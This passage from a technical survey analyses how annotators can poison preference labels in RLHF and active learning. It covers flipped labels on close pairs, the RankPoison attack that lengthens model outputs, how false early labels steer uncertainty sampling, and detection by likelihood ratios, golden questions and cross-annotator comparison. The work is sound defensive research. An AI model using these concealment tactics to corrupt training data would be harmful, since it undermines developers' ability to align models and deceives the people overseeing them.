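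Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, provides some evidence from real votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 votes for a small set whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In those votes, users had preferred the answers of much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, to those of GPT-4-1106-preview. Neither pair was close, as the scores made GPT-4-1106-preview the clear favourite in both.

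This evidence applies more directly to removing or adding votes than to flipping them. Removing a surprising vote has a large effect because |r| is close to 1, but flipping a vote shifts the gradient by the same amount whether the original vote was surprising or expected.

### Equal labels, equal accuracy and equal flip share

A simplified comparison shows how the choice of baseline affects the answer. It uses one parameter direction, with x = 1 for every label and no regularisation, and assumes that an actively queried label adds 0.25 to H, as a perfectly close pair does, while a randomly chosen label adds 0.1 on average.

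| Comparison | Active selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Equal labels, one flip | 100 labels, H = 25, movement 0.04 | 100 labels, H = 10, movement 0.10 |
| Equal accuracy, one flip | 40 labels, H = 10, movement 0.10 | 100 labels, H = 10, movement 0.10 |
| Equal accuracy, 5% of labels flipped | 2 flips, movement 0.20 | 5 flips, movement 0.50 |

With 100 labels each, one flip moves the estimate less than half as far under active selection as under random selection. If the developers use active selection to collect fewer labels instead, 40 active labels give the same accuracy as 100 random ones, and one flip moves the estimate equally far with either dataset. The flip is 2.5 per cent of the active labels and only 1 per cent of the random ones, but the extra information in each active label exactly offsets this. If the attacker can flip the same share of labels in each dataset, they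 have fewer flips under active selection and do less damage.

The result in the last row generalises. If an attacker flips a share s of the labels and each label adds w to H, the estimate moves by s/w, whatever the number of labels. The honest sampling error has a standard deviation of 1/√H, so it shrinks as labels are added. It is about 0.32 at H = 10 and falls to 0.1 with 1,000 random labels, but flipping 5 per cent of those labels still moves the estimate by 0.5.

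The table counts only labels that the attacker changes. If 5 per cent of answers instead come from people who always choose B, the difference between active and random selection grows. About one of the two malicious answers under active selection would differ from an honest one, compared with about 4.4 of the five under random selection, assuming that each random pair has the 89–11 split that gives p(1−p) = 0.1. The movements are then about 0.10 and 0.44 respectively. An exact refit reduces the random-selection figure for five actual flips from 0.50 to about 0.43.

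All these results depend on the assumption that active selection chooses pairs with a large p(1−p). This is reasonable for uncertainty sampling, but much less so for rules that ignore the margin.

### Where active selection does make a flip more harmful

A rule that maximises leverage picks, by definition, the pair whose margin a flip would move most, which needn't be a close pair. In the four-pair pool, it picks pair 4, where annotators choose A about 98 per cent of the time. If all the labels came from pairs like this one and an attacker flipped 5 per cent of them, the share of A answers would fall from 98 to 93 per cent and the margin from 4 to about 2.6. Since x has length 2.24, θ would move by about 0.62 in the direction of x, compared with 0.43 in the random example. Active selection increases the damage here because it picks clear pairs.

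Repeating a query reduces the effect of a flipped label on its own pair's predicted probability, because each repeat adds information about the same direction. Without regularisation, the values of p(1−p) × leverage for all labelled pairs sum to the number of parameters d, so their average over N labels is d/N, whichever rule chose the pairs. Active selection therefore cannot raise the average effect at equal N. It can only change how evenly the effect is spread across labels. A fully optimised D-optimal design gives every queried pair the same value of p(1−p) × leverage, whereas a random sample can leave an isolated pair with far more than the average.

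If active selection reduces the number of labels N from 100 to 40, a flip changes the predicted probability on its own pair by an average of 2.5 percentage points instead of 1. By this measure, a flipped label does more harm when there are fewer labels. But the fitted parameters θ move equally far in both cases, and that movement is the better measure of the harm to all the other pairs.

Early rounds are also more vulnerable because H is still small. With four perfectly close pairs labelled, H is 1 and the formula gives a movement of 1.0, compared with 0.04 after 100 such labels. Much of this early damage is temporary if the developers refit on the full dataset, because later labels increase H and reduce the influence of every earlier one. By the end of training, an early flip moves the model no further than a late flip on the same pair, unless the early flip changed which pairs were queried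 in between.

A flipped label can do lasting damage in a direction that annotators label only once. In the pool constructed by Das and colleagues, one odd prompt provides all the information about its direction. Suppose that prompt has x = 1 and the model is fitted with a regularisation penalty of 0.05θ². One honest label in favour of A gives a fitted margin of 1.63 and an 84 per cent chance that A wins. Flipping the label changes the margin to −1.63 and the chance to 16 per cent, which reverses the model's prediction for that prompt and for any later prompt whose two responses differ mainly in the same direction.

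A flipped label on the odd prompt does not necessarily leave the developers worse off than random sampling would, because random sampling would almost certainly have missed that prompt and left the model ranking its two responses wrongly anyway. The attacker mainly removes the benefit of active selection.

The calculation also assumes that other labels can outweigh a false one. Some learners instead permanently discard every hypothesis that contradicts an answer, so one false answer can eliminate the correct hypothesis no matter how many honest answers follow.

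### Parameters, orderings and reward

A change in θ matters to users only if it changes which options the model prefers. Multiplying θ by a positive constant leaves every ordering unchanged, so a flipped label that shortens θ without changing its direction makes the model less confident but reverses none of its preferences.

This partly supports the intuition about close pairs. On a close pair θ·x is near zero, so x is nearly perpendicular to θ. Suppose H is 10 times the identity matrix and θ = (1, 2). A flip on a tied pair with x of length 1 moves θ sideways by 0.1 and turns it by about 2.6 degrees. If feature differences are spread evenly over all directions, this reverses the model's ordering on about 1.4 per cent of pairs. A flip on an equally long x that points along θ also moves θ by 0.1, but it only shortens θ and reverses no pairs, so the flip on the close pair does more harm.

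Active selection reduces this harm if it collects more information about those sideways directions. If H = 25 in those directions, as in the example with equal labels, the flip turns θ by only about 1 degree and reverses the model's preference on 0.6 per cent of pairs.

The effect of flipped votes on a leaderboard depends heavily on how it is measured. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that three well-chosen flips could change the top model. But after 30 chosen flips, the ranking of all 64 models still had a Kendall's tau of about 0.985 with the original. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, so this value corresponds to about 15 reversals among 2,016 pairs of models. Thirty random flips barely changed the ranking. The leading models had similar scores, so their order was easy to reverse, but the votes that decide such an order can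 involve much weaker models, as in the two upset votes.

At the boundary between ranks 22 and 23, one flip was enough to swap the order of two models by estimated score, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 12 flips to place the lower model above the other with no overlap between the models' confidence intervals. A leaderboard that reported models with overlapping intervals as tied would therefore be harder to manipulate than one that reported only their order. A reward model usually has far fewer comparisons per response than a leaderboard has per model, so these counts do not transfer directly to RLHF.

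Reversed orderings also differ in how much reward is lost. If the model wrongly prefers a response whose true score is 0.1 lower, choosing it loses 0.1 units of reward, so an error on a close pair does little harm on that pair. The larger harm comes from generalisation, because the same change in θ affects other prompts.

Suppose a false label lowers all margins by δ, and the true margins are evenly spread near zero, with 10 per cent of pairs in each unit of margin. The fitted model then reverses the 10δ per cent of pairs with true margins between 0 and δ, and loses δ/2 on each of them on average. The expected loss per pair is therefore 0.05δ². In the example with equal flip shares, the loss is 0.002 for the movement of 0.2 and 0.0125 for the movement of 0.5. The movement is 2.5 times as large under random selection, and the loss is about six times as large. Reinforcement learning can lose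 more than this, because it searches for responses with high predicted rewards instead of choosing between two fixed ones.

Honest labels can also reduce reward if they are spread unevenly across pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) compares DPO on three responses under two sets of honest label counts. With 10 labels for each of the three pairs, DPO raised the average reward above the starting policy's. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, it reversed the order of the three responses and lowered the average reward.

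Active selection changes these counts deliberately. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore evaluates a choice of pairs by the performance of the final policy, a more direct measure than the accuracy of θ. To measure the effect of false labels, researchers need to compare an attacked active run with an honest active run as well as with random sampling. Otherwise they may blame the attacker for a loss that the selection rule alone would have caused.

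## Why false labels on close pairs look like honest disagreement

Close pairs help an attacker because a false label on one is hard to tell from an honest one. Developers can detect a false label only if a malicious annotator is more likely than an honest annotator to give that answer, and on an evenly split pair the two probabilities may be nearly the same. Flipping a label on a close pair shifts the gradient no more than flipping one on a clear pair with the same feature difference.

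### Surprise and the likelihood ratio

The surprise of an answer, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability that an honest annotator would give it. On a pair that honest annotators split 98 to 2, the unpopular answer has a surprise of 3.9 nats and the popular one 0.02. On a pair they split evenly, either answer has a surprise of 0.69.

If p comes from the model, the surprise of a label equals its logistic preference loss, so removing the labels with the highest loss removes the most surprising ones. This can catch a false label on a clear pair. But on a pair with a margin of zero, true and false labels have the same loss, and uncertainty sampling collects mostly pairs with margins near zero.

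A better test, the likelihood ratio, also accounts for what an attacker would do. It divides the probability of an answer under malicious behaviour by its probability under honest behaviour. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms. If a malicious annotator reverses every honest answer, the unpopular answer on a 98–2 pair has a ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49. On a fifty-fifty pair the ratio is 1, so no number of labels of such pairs would expose this annotator. As the previous section showed, reversing one's own opinion on these pairs also does no harm on average. To do damage there, an annotator has to favour one side consistently, and evidence of this builds up gradually.

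### How many labels it takes to detect a lean

Suppose an annotator chooses the longer response 60 per cent of the time on pairs where honest annotators would choose it half the time. Each vote for the longer response has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each vote for the shorter one has a ratio of 0.8. The average evidence per label is

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.020 nats.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes log 20 = 3.0 nats of evidence, or about 150 labels. If an annotator always chose the longer response, each label would give 0.69 nats, and the odds would reach 32 to 1 after five labels.

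In practice, 150 labels would often be too few. That figure is an average, and about half of the annotators with a 60–40 lean would still be below 20 to 1 at that point. It also assumes even starting odds that an annotator is malicious. If one annotator in twenty is malicious, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the chance that a given suspect is malicious to only about a half, and reaching overall odds of 20 to 1 takes about 295 labels. The developers also don't know in advance that length is the attribute to test. If 100 attributes are equally plausible, they need another 4.6 nats of evidence, or about 230 more labels.

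Few annotators answer this many questions. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five answers on each of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, an average of roughly 19 to 32 answers each, not counting comparisons that the researchers later dropped. Even if every comparison had been a tie, a typical annotator's 60–40 lean would have produced odds of less than 2 to 1.

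The next table compares annotators who do equal harm per label. Each one chooses A ten percentage points less often than honest annotators. If the feature differences are equal, each label therefore causes, on average, a tenth of the damage of a full flip.

| Honest split | Malicious annotator's split | Evidence per label (nats) | Labels needed for 20 to 1 | Damage by then, in full flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
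| 50–50 | 40–60 | 0.020 | 149 | 15 |
| 90–10 | 80–20 | 0.044 | 67 | 6.7 |
| 98–2 | 88–12 | 0.120 | 25 | 2.5 |

An attacker who targets fifty-fifty pairs can do six times as much damage before the evidence against them reaches 20 to 1 as one who targets 98–2 pairs. If honest labelers choose an answer with probability p and the attacker shifts that probability by a small δ, each label adds approximately δ²/(2p(1−p)) of evidence. The same p(1−p) measures how much information a label gives the model about the margin. Honest answers vary most on close pairs, so labels on those pairs are the most informative, and false ones are the hardest to detect.

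The evidence from each label grows with the square of δ, while the damage grows only in proportion to δ. An attacker who can supply many labels can therefore do more total damage with a smaller lean before the evidence reaches a given level. With a 55–45 lean on tied pairs, the evidence takes about 600 labels to reach 20 to 1, and by then the attacker has done as much damage as 30 full flips. An attacker with only 30 labels would have to lean heavily or accept having little effect.

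How hard a false label is to detect depends on the selection rule. Rules based on leverage can send annotators to clear pairs, where a flipped label is easy to notice. But developers who use the two-stage rule of Muldrew and colleagues can't discard surprising answers as suspicious without losing the labels the rule was designed to find.

### How often honest annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores into preferences. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition,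 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. On 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

Three of the researchers then looked for causes in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
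| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most honest disagreements over close pairs concern taste or interpretation, so a dissenting label often reflects a stable opinion that more care would not change. This fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that disagreement is random noise. An honest annotator who prefers short answers can therefore have the same voting record as an attacker trying to make a model terse.

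Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two domain experts assigned to each MultiPref pair disagreed with each other 50.1 per cent of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of these pairs. A test that treated the crowd's answer as the honest one would count those experts' answers as errors. The two groups disagreed as often when the models being compared differed widely in quality as when they were similar.

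People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Asking annotators to confirm their answers may not help much, because Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that people failed to notice 91 per cent of the time when the experimenter secretly swapped their preference.

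Published agreement figures can hide this variation. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 when Zhang and colleagues used all the annotations. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after keeping the three annotations of each pair that agreed most and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. The datasets also differ in other ways, including how the researchers recruited annotators, so the filtering explains only part of the gap.

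This kind of filter works well against a false answer on a clear pair. If four honest annotators score a pair 2, 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, the filter removes a malicious −2 as an outlier. If the honest scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the filtered average rounds to zero, and the developers leave the pair out of reward-model training. But if a malicious annotator adds a score of 1, the three closest scores are all 1, so the filter discards both honest votes for the other response and keeps the malicious score.

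### Reward models are decisive where annotators split

A reward model's margin may not show which pairs will divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with two larger public ones. A model trained to predict averaged HelpSteer2 scores gave the two responses an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The gap was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

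They then used a small reward gap to identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that also predicted how much annotators would vary did better, reaching at most 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but this is still too low to rely on for a single pair.

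A test based on the model's margin can therefore mislead the developers. If the model predicts a tie but nine out of ten honest annotators would choose A, a false vote for B has a surprise of 0.69 nats under the model's prediction and 2.3 nats under the annotators' actual rate of choosing B. The test would miss evidence that is present in the annotators' own answers. If the model is instead confident about a pair that divides honest annotators, a filter based on loss would remove honest answers.

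### Test questions with known answers

Annotation companies often mix in golden questions, whose answers are known in advance, to check whether annotators are paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the task. When either answer is equally likely to be correct, nobody can tell a careful choice from a guess.

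In one version of their annotator model, an annotator answers carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses. If a careful annotator chooses A with probability p, the overall chance of choosing A is θp + (1−θ)/2. At p = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every θ, so the answer gives no information about effort. The selection method therefore reverses uncertainty sampling by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six preference datasets they checked, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

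In a test of the questions, 90 workers from the recruitment platform Prolific each judged nine pairs for safety, two of which were golden questions. Half of the workers got ordinary-looking golden questions, and the others got the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Among workers with the ordinary-looking questions, those who answered both correctly were right on 92.2 per cent of the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one were right on 81.1 per cent. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent, so the ordinary-looking questions separated good workers from poor ones slightly better.

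The other seven pairs were clear too, because the researchers chose only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9. The experiment shows that mistakes on some clear pairs predict mistakes on others. It doesn't measure behavior on close pairs, which would have had no correct answer to score against.

An attacker can pass every golden question without recognising any of them, by answering all clear pairs honestly and favouring their chosen side only on close ones. Golden questions still restrict the attacker, because someone who flips one clear pair in ten has only a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 of them. The questions protect the clear pairs, where a flip does at least as much harm as on a close pair, but not the close pairs.

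Careless annotators can adapt as well. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that if workers choose their effort to earn a bonus, they reduce it until they are just good enough to pass. The variance of the test result then falls only as 1/√(n log n) with n golden questions, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed. At that rate, going from 10 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. The parameter θ in their model can represent a diligent worker or a random guesser, but not someone who lies on purpose.

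### RankPoison and the small reward gap

Work on fixed datasets provides early evidence that attackers can hide false labels among close pairs. *RLHFPoison* describes RankPoison, an attack that makes a model's answers longer by flipping 5 per cent of the labels in a safety dataset. The attack considers only the quarter of training examples with the smallest reward gap, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data, and from these it flips the pairs whose answers differ most in length. The restriction to small reward gaps is meant to preserve the poisoned reward model's performance on safety, since a large drop would alert the developers.

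The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, and gave the attacker access to the entire dataset. The first row of results is for a model trained on clean labels.

| Training labels | Reward-model accuracy on safety | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.9% | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips that favour longer responses | 69.9% | 57.1% | 13.7% |
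| RankPoison with the filter | 69.0% | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 65.8% | 82.4% | 16.7% |
| RankPoison with the filter, after removal of the 5% of examples with the highest loss | 69.9% | 65.3% | 12.0% |

*RLHFPoison* shows a trade-off between effect and concealment. Without the filter, the attack lengthened more answers but lowered the reward model's accuracy by about four points, compared with only one point with the filter. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of close pairs, because removing the filter also let the attack choose pairs with larger differences in length.

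Removing the highest-loss examples only partly reduced the attack's effect on length, and the share of harmful answers rose. One possible reason is that the developers' filter also removed honest labels that the model had not yet learned to predict. Random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers without lowering accuracy, so accuracy alone is not a reliable way to detect bad labels. Similarly, in Wu's experiments, corrupting between a sixth and a third of labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the usual pairwise accuracy.

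*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a later study of text-to-image models, tested statistical detectors on individual poisoned pairs. In some tests, the detector did worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of poisoned pairs than of clean ones. The attack used optimised perturbations, which a hired annotator cannot make, so the results support the general claim that single-pair tests are difficult more than any particular detection rate for flipped labels.

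### Comparing annotators with each other

The likelihood ratio is a reason to use many answers from each annotator and compare them with other people's answers to the same pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that does this. For each vote, the test calculates a p-value, the share of earlier votes on the same pair of models that were at least as favourable to one side. It then adds up −2 log p over the user's votes and flags the user if the sum exceeds a threshold. The researchers tried it on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them anomalous. It missed the other 12 anomalous users, who behaved normally some of the time.

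By the same arithmetic, the test is weak on close pairs. If votes take only two values and earlier users split evenly, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.5, which adds 1.39 to the sum, while the threshold rises by about 2 per vote. Someone who always chose the same side on evenly split pairs would therefore never reach the threshold, although a likelihood ratio test for bias toward that side would detect them after five votes. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, uses the same p-value test.

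*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates the likelihood of a user's whole voting record under normal behaviour. In simulations, this method identified attackers who always voted for a target model and otherwise voted at random, but failed when they followed the public ranking on all other pairs. The researchers then published a slightly altered ranking so that attackers who copied it could be detected. Adding more noise to the ranking improved detection but made it less accurate.

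For preference learning, the simplest improvement is to have several annotators label some of the same close pairs. If the model predicts a tie but most annotators choose A, their answers show that the pair is fairly clear. Suppose they split 90 to 10 in favour of A. Two answers for B on such pairs are then 81 times as likely from someone who reverses every honest opinion as from an honest annotator, whereas the model's estimate would make them equally likely from either. A later section covers the cost of repeated labels and their use as a defence.

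On pairs where the colleagues split evenly, the developers have to look for a consistent lean. They can test whether an attribute such as length or formatting predicts one annotator's answers better than other people's. They need a realistic baseline for this comparison because honest annotators lean too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators chose the first option in 52.8 to 70.0 per cent of comparisons. A 60–40 lean towards the first option would be near the middle of that range, and collecting more labels would measure it more precisely without showing that it was malicious. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), working conditions could also plausibly push many raters in the same direction.

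The way annotators read may also help to separate the causes of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that longer reading paths and repeated loops through the text were associated with disagreement, and that re-reading was also associated with how far annotators agreed. These signals could help to distinguish a difficult choice from a hasty one, but a patient attacker could read as carefully as anyone else.

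Removing everyone with an unusual record also has a drawback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts. A lean is therefore better treated as a reason to give the annotator more shared pairs than as proof of malice.

Evidence becomes stronger when several accounts lean the same unusual way. Ten accounts with 15 answers each give the 150 labels needed to detect a 60–40 lean, as long as the developers had a reason to group those accounts before they looked at the answers. The developers also need a short list of attributes to test. *SAFER* (2025) offers one way to find candidates. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into interpretable features, to identify which features are linked to problematic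 preference labels.

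## How early false labels redirect later queries

A false label that passes for honest disagreement can also change which pairs annotators see next. If refitting the model on that label gives some pairs a large margin of the wrong sign, uncertainty sampling skips them and selects pairs with smaller margins. Honest labels on the skipped pairs would expose the error, but annotators never see those pairs.

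### One false answer in a binary search

Binary search is the simplest example of this loop. Suppose developers have ranked 1,023 responses from worst (item 1) to best (item 1,023) and want to place a new response among them. Binary search compares the new response with the middle item, discards the half of the list that the answer rules out, and repeats the process on the other half. Ten comparisons determine its place. In this example, the new response is better than 700 of the items, and honest annotators always choose the better response.

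The search first compares the new response with item 512. A malicious annotator falsely chooses item 512, so the search discards that item and everything above it. The next nine questions compare the new response with items 256, 384, 448 and so on up to 511. It is better than all of them, so honest answers move it to the top of the shortened list, with 511 items below it, which is 189 places too low.

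| Way of placing the response | Comparisons | Typical error with honest answers | Shift caused by one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 0 | 189 places, if the first answer is false |
| Comparison with every item | 1,023 | 0 | 1 place |
| Comparison with random items | 10 | about 150 places | about 102 places |

When the developers compare the new response with random items, they estimate its place from the share of comparisons it wins. Ten comparisons give only a rough share, and one flipped label changes that share by a tenth, which moves the estimate by 102 places. The sampling error and the flip together produce a typical error of about 180 places, close to the 189 of the attacked binary search. The attacker has therefore removed most of the accuracy that binary search had gained over random selection.

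The result for all 1,023 comparisons also assumes only one false answer. One false answer in ten is 10 per cent, and at that rate 1,023 answers would include about 102 false ones, enough to move the response 102 places.

The timing of the flip also matters. The next table shows where the search ends if exactly one of the ten answers is false.

| False answer | Item compared | Items below at the end | Error in places |
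|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 512 | 511 | 189 |
| 2nd | 768 | 768 | 68 |
| 3rd | 640 | 639 | 61 |
| 4th | 704 | 704 | 4 |
| 5th | 672 | 671 | 29 |
| 6th | 688 | 687 | 13 |
| 7th | 696 | 695 | 5 |
| 8th | 700 | 699 | 1 |
| 9th | 702 | 702 | 2 |
| 10th | 701 | 701 | 1 |

The search always ends next to the item on which the annotator lied, so the error is the distance between that item and the new response's true place. A false fourth answer does less harm than a false fifth because the fourth comparison is with item 704, which is nearly tied with the new response. False early answers are dangerous here because they tend to concern pairs in which one response is clearly better.

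In binary search, a false first answer moves the estimated place by about 257 places, averaged over all possible true places. This is 2.5 times the effect of flipping one of ten random comparisons. A flip at a random point in the search moves the estimate by about 52 places, half as much as under random selection.

The example shows that a single answer can exclude the truth when the algorithm never revisits its decisions, but it doesn't show that preference learning behaves this way. Honest annotators in the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the worse response, so a plain binary search would go wrong even without an attacker. Ranking algorithms for noisy comparisons are designed to handle such mistakes. The insertion method in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) starts with a guess of how far the new item is from its neighbours. If the guess is too large,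 the method will probably leave the item unplaced and try a smaller guess, instead of putting it in the wrong position. Handling mistakes requires more comparisons. The binary-search method in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) needs four times as many when developers halve the error they will tolerate. Both methods deal with random mistakes, and a later section covers guarantees against deliberate ones.

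### Learners that can change their minds

A learner can also allow for false answers by never ruling out a place. Suppose it assumes that one answer in twenty is false, starts with equal probability on every place, and always asks about the item that splits the probability in half. After the false first answer, it gives the upper half of the list a probability of 5 per cent instead of zero. The next four honest answers favour the new response, and each multiplies this probability by 1.9, raising it to 9.5, 18, 34 and then 65 per cent. The sixth question is therefore about an item near number 630, which is back in the correct half.

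This protection requires more questions even if nobody lies. An answer assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of being false provides about 0.71 bits instead of 1, so finding the place takes about 14 questions instead of 10.

Preference models resemble this second learner, because later labels can outweigh a false one. That requires the selection rule to choose pairs that bear on the error, which uncertainty sampling may not do.

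In this example, a large pool contains two kinds of pair. On tied pairs, whose feature difference is (1, 0), honest annotators split evenly. On clear pairs, whose feature difference is (0, 1), 98 per cent of honest annotators choose A. The developers start with three labels. Two are on tied pairs, one for A and one for B. The third is on a clear pair, where a malicious annotator chose B. With the same penalty as in the odd-prompt example (0.05 times the squared length of θ), the fitted weights are (0, −1.63), so the model gives A a 16 per cent chance on every clear pair.

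Uncertainty sampling selects a tied pair because the margin is zero on the tied pairs and −1.63 on the clear pairs. The answers on tied pairs keep the first weight near zero, so the rule continues to choose them. It returns to the clear pairs only if chance moves the first weight beyond 1.63 in either direction. This would happen if the next six answers all agreed, which has a probability of 1 in 32. If the rule doesn't return to the clear pairs, the developers can buy hundreds of labels and still have a model that ranks every clear pair the wrong way round.

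An honest first label would have given the clear pairs a margin of +1.63, and uncertainty sampling would also have skipped them. The rule uses only the size of the margin, so it cannot distinguish correct confidence from false confidence. *D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) describes the same weakness in text classifiers, which can become "confidently wrong" on examples that active learning then never selects. In its tests with 100 to 300 labels, choosing the most uncertain examples occasionally produced a classifier with an extremely low score.

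### Uncertainty sampling and the zero-one loss

The two-kind pool is an extreme case. Mussmann and Liang (2018) give a more general account in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*. Zero-one loss is the share of cases that a model classifies wrongly. For preferences, it is the share of pairs on which the model predicts the wrong winner.

Their argument starts from a single refit. As in the calculation for a flipped label, one new example moves the parameters by minus its gradient multiplied by a preconditioner, a matrix close to H⁻¹. If the developers choose examples at random, the average step reduces the logistic loss over the whole population. Under uncertainty sampling, the new examples lie near the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. A small change in the parameters alters the predicted winner only for examples near this boundary,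 so their labels show which change would reduce the number of wrong predictions. The average step then follows the gradient of a smoothed zero-one loss, although the algorithm still minimises the logistic loss on the labels it has.

The logistic loss has a single minimum, but the zero-one loss can have several. Uncertainty sampling can stop at a local minimum of the zero-one loss, where every small change to the parameters makes the predictions worse even though a distant setting would be much better. Mussmann and Liang illustrate this with four clusters of points, two for each class. Four boundaries are local minima, and each misclassifies one cluster, with errors of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Uncertainty sampling began with one labelled point from each class and, depending on those points, ended at any of the four boundaries. Random sampling ended near 20 per cent error, so uncertainty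 sampling could halve or double the error.

They also ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 real datasets, with starting sets of 2 to 7,000 labels. Larger starting sets reduced average error and variation between runs. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most starting-set sizes. They recommend starting with far more than one label per class.

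Their proofs assume a stream of examples, strong regularisation and a loss that is exactly linear near zero margin. The logistic loss is only approximately linear there. All their labels came from the original datasets, so they did not test what happens when someone falsifies the starting set. However, a false label can change the starting point, and the starting point can determine which minimum the algorithm reaches.

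This does not mean that every false start is permanent. Suppose a linear Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ* describes honest annotators exactly, and let m* = θ*·x be the true margin of a pair. On pairs that the current model considers tied, the average honest label pushes θ in the direction of the average of

tanh(m*/2) · x.

The component of this push along θ* is the average of tanh(m*/2) · m*, which is never negative because the two factors have the same sign. It is zero only if every pair that the model scores as tied really is tied. As long as the pool contains pairs that the model scores as tied but annotators do not, honest labels keep a wrong model from settling.

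The pool with two kinds of pair contains no such pairs, since its only zero margins belong to true ties. With Mussmann and Liang's four clusters, learning fails instead because no straight boundary separates the classes. A false label is therefore likely to cause lasting damage when the pool has gaps, the model is too simple to represent the annotators' preferences, or the budget runs out before the correction is complete.

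### Biased starting sets with honest labels

Several experiments have measured how long the effect of a starting set lasts. *Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again. The experiment drew 150 random starting sets of 400 labels and added 1,500 labels to each by uncertainty sampling. For each racial group, it compared how often the model was confident about members of the group with how often it was confident about everyone else. Models with a larger gap for a group after the first 400 labels tended to have a larger gap after all 1,900.

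The relationship was moderate. Within each group, the initial gap explained 12 to 26 per cent of the variation in the final gap. The experiment had no comparison runs with random queries. The original 400 labels still made up 21 per cent of the final data, so some of their influence would have remained however the developers chose the other 1,500. The gap measures confidence, which can differ between groups even when accuracy is the same.

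Larger models sometimes depend much less on where they start. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) ran active learning on eight text datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million examples and checked how many of the selected examples were the same across runs.

| Classifier | Overlap between runs with the same starting set | Overlap between runs with different starting sets |
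|---|---|---|
| FastText, a small neural network | 44–81% | 43–80% |
| Naive Bayes, a simpler word-count model | 100% | 14–90% |

FastText selected mostly the same examples whatever the starting set, and changing that set reduced the overlap by at most about six percentage points on any dataset. For naive Bayes, the starting set hardly mattered on some datasets and changed most of the selection on others. These runs acquired tens of thousands of labels or more, so they provide little evidence about an RLHF project that collects a few hundred.

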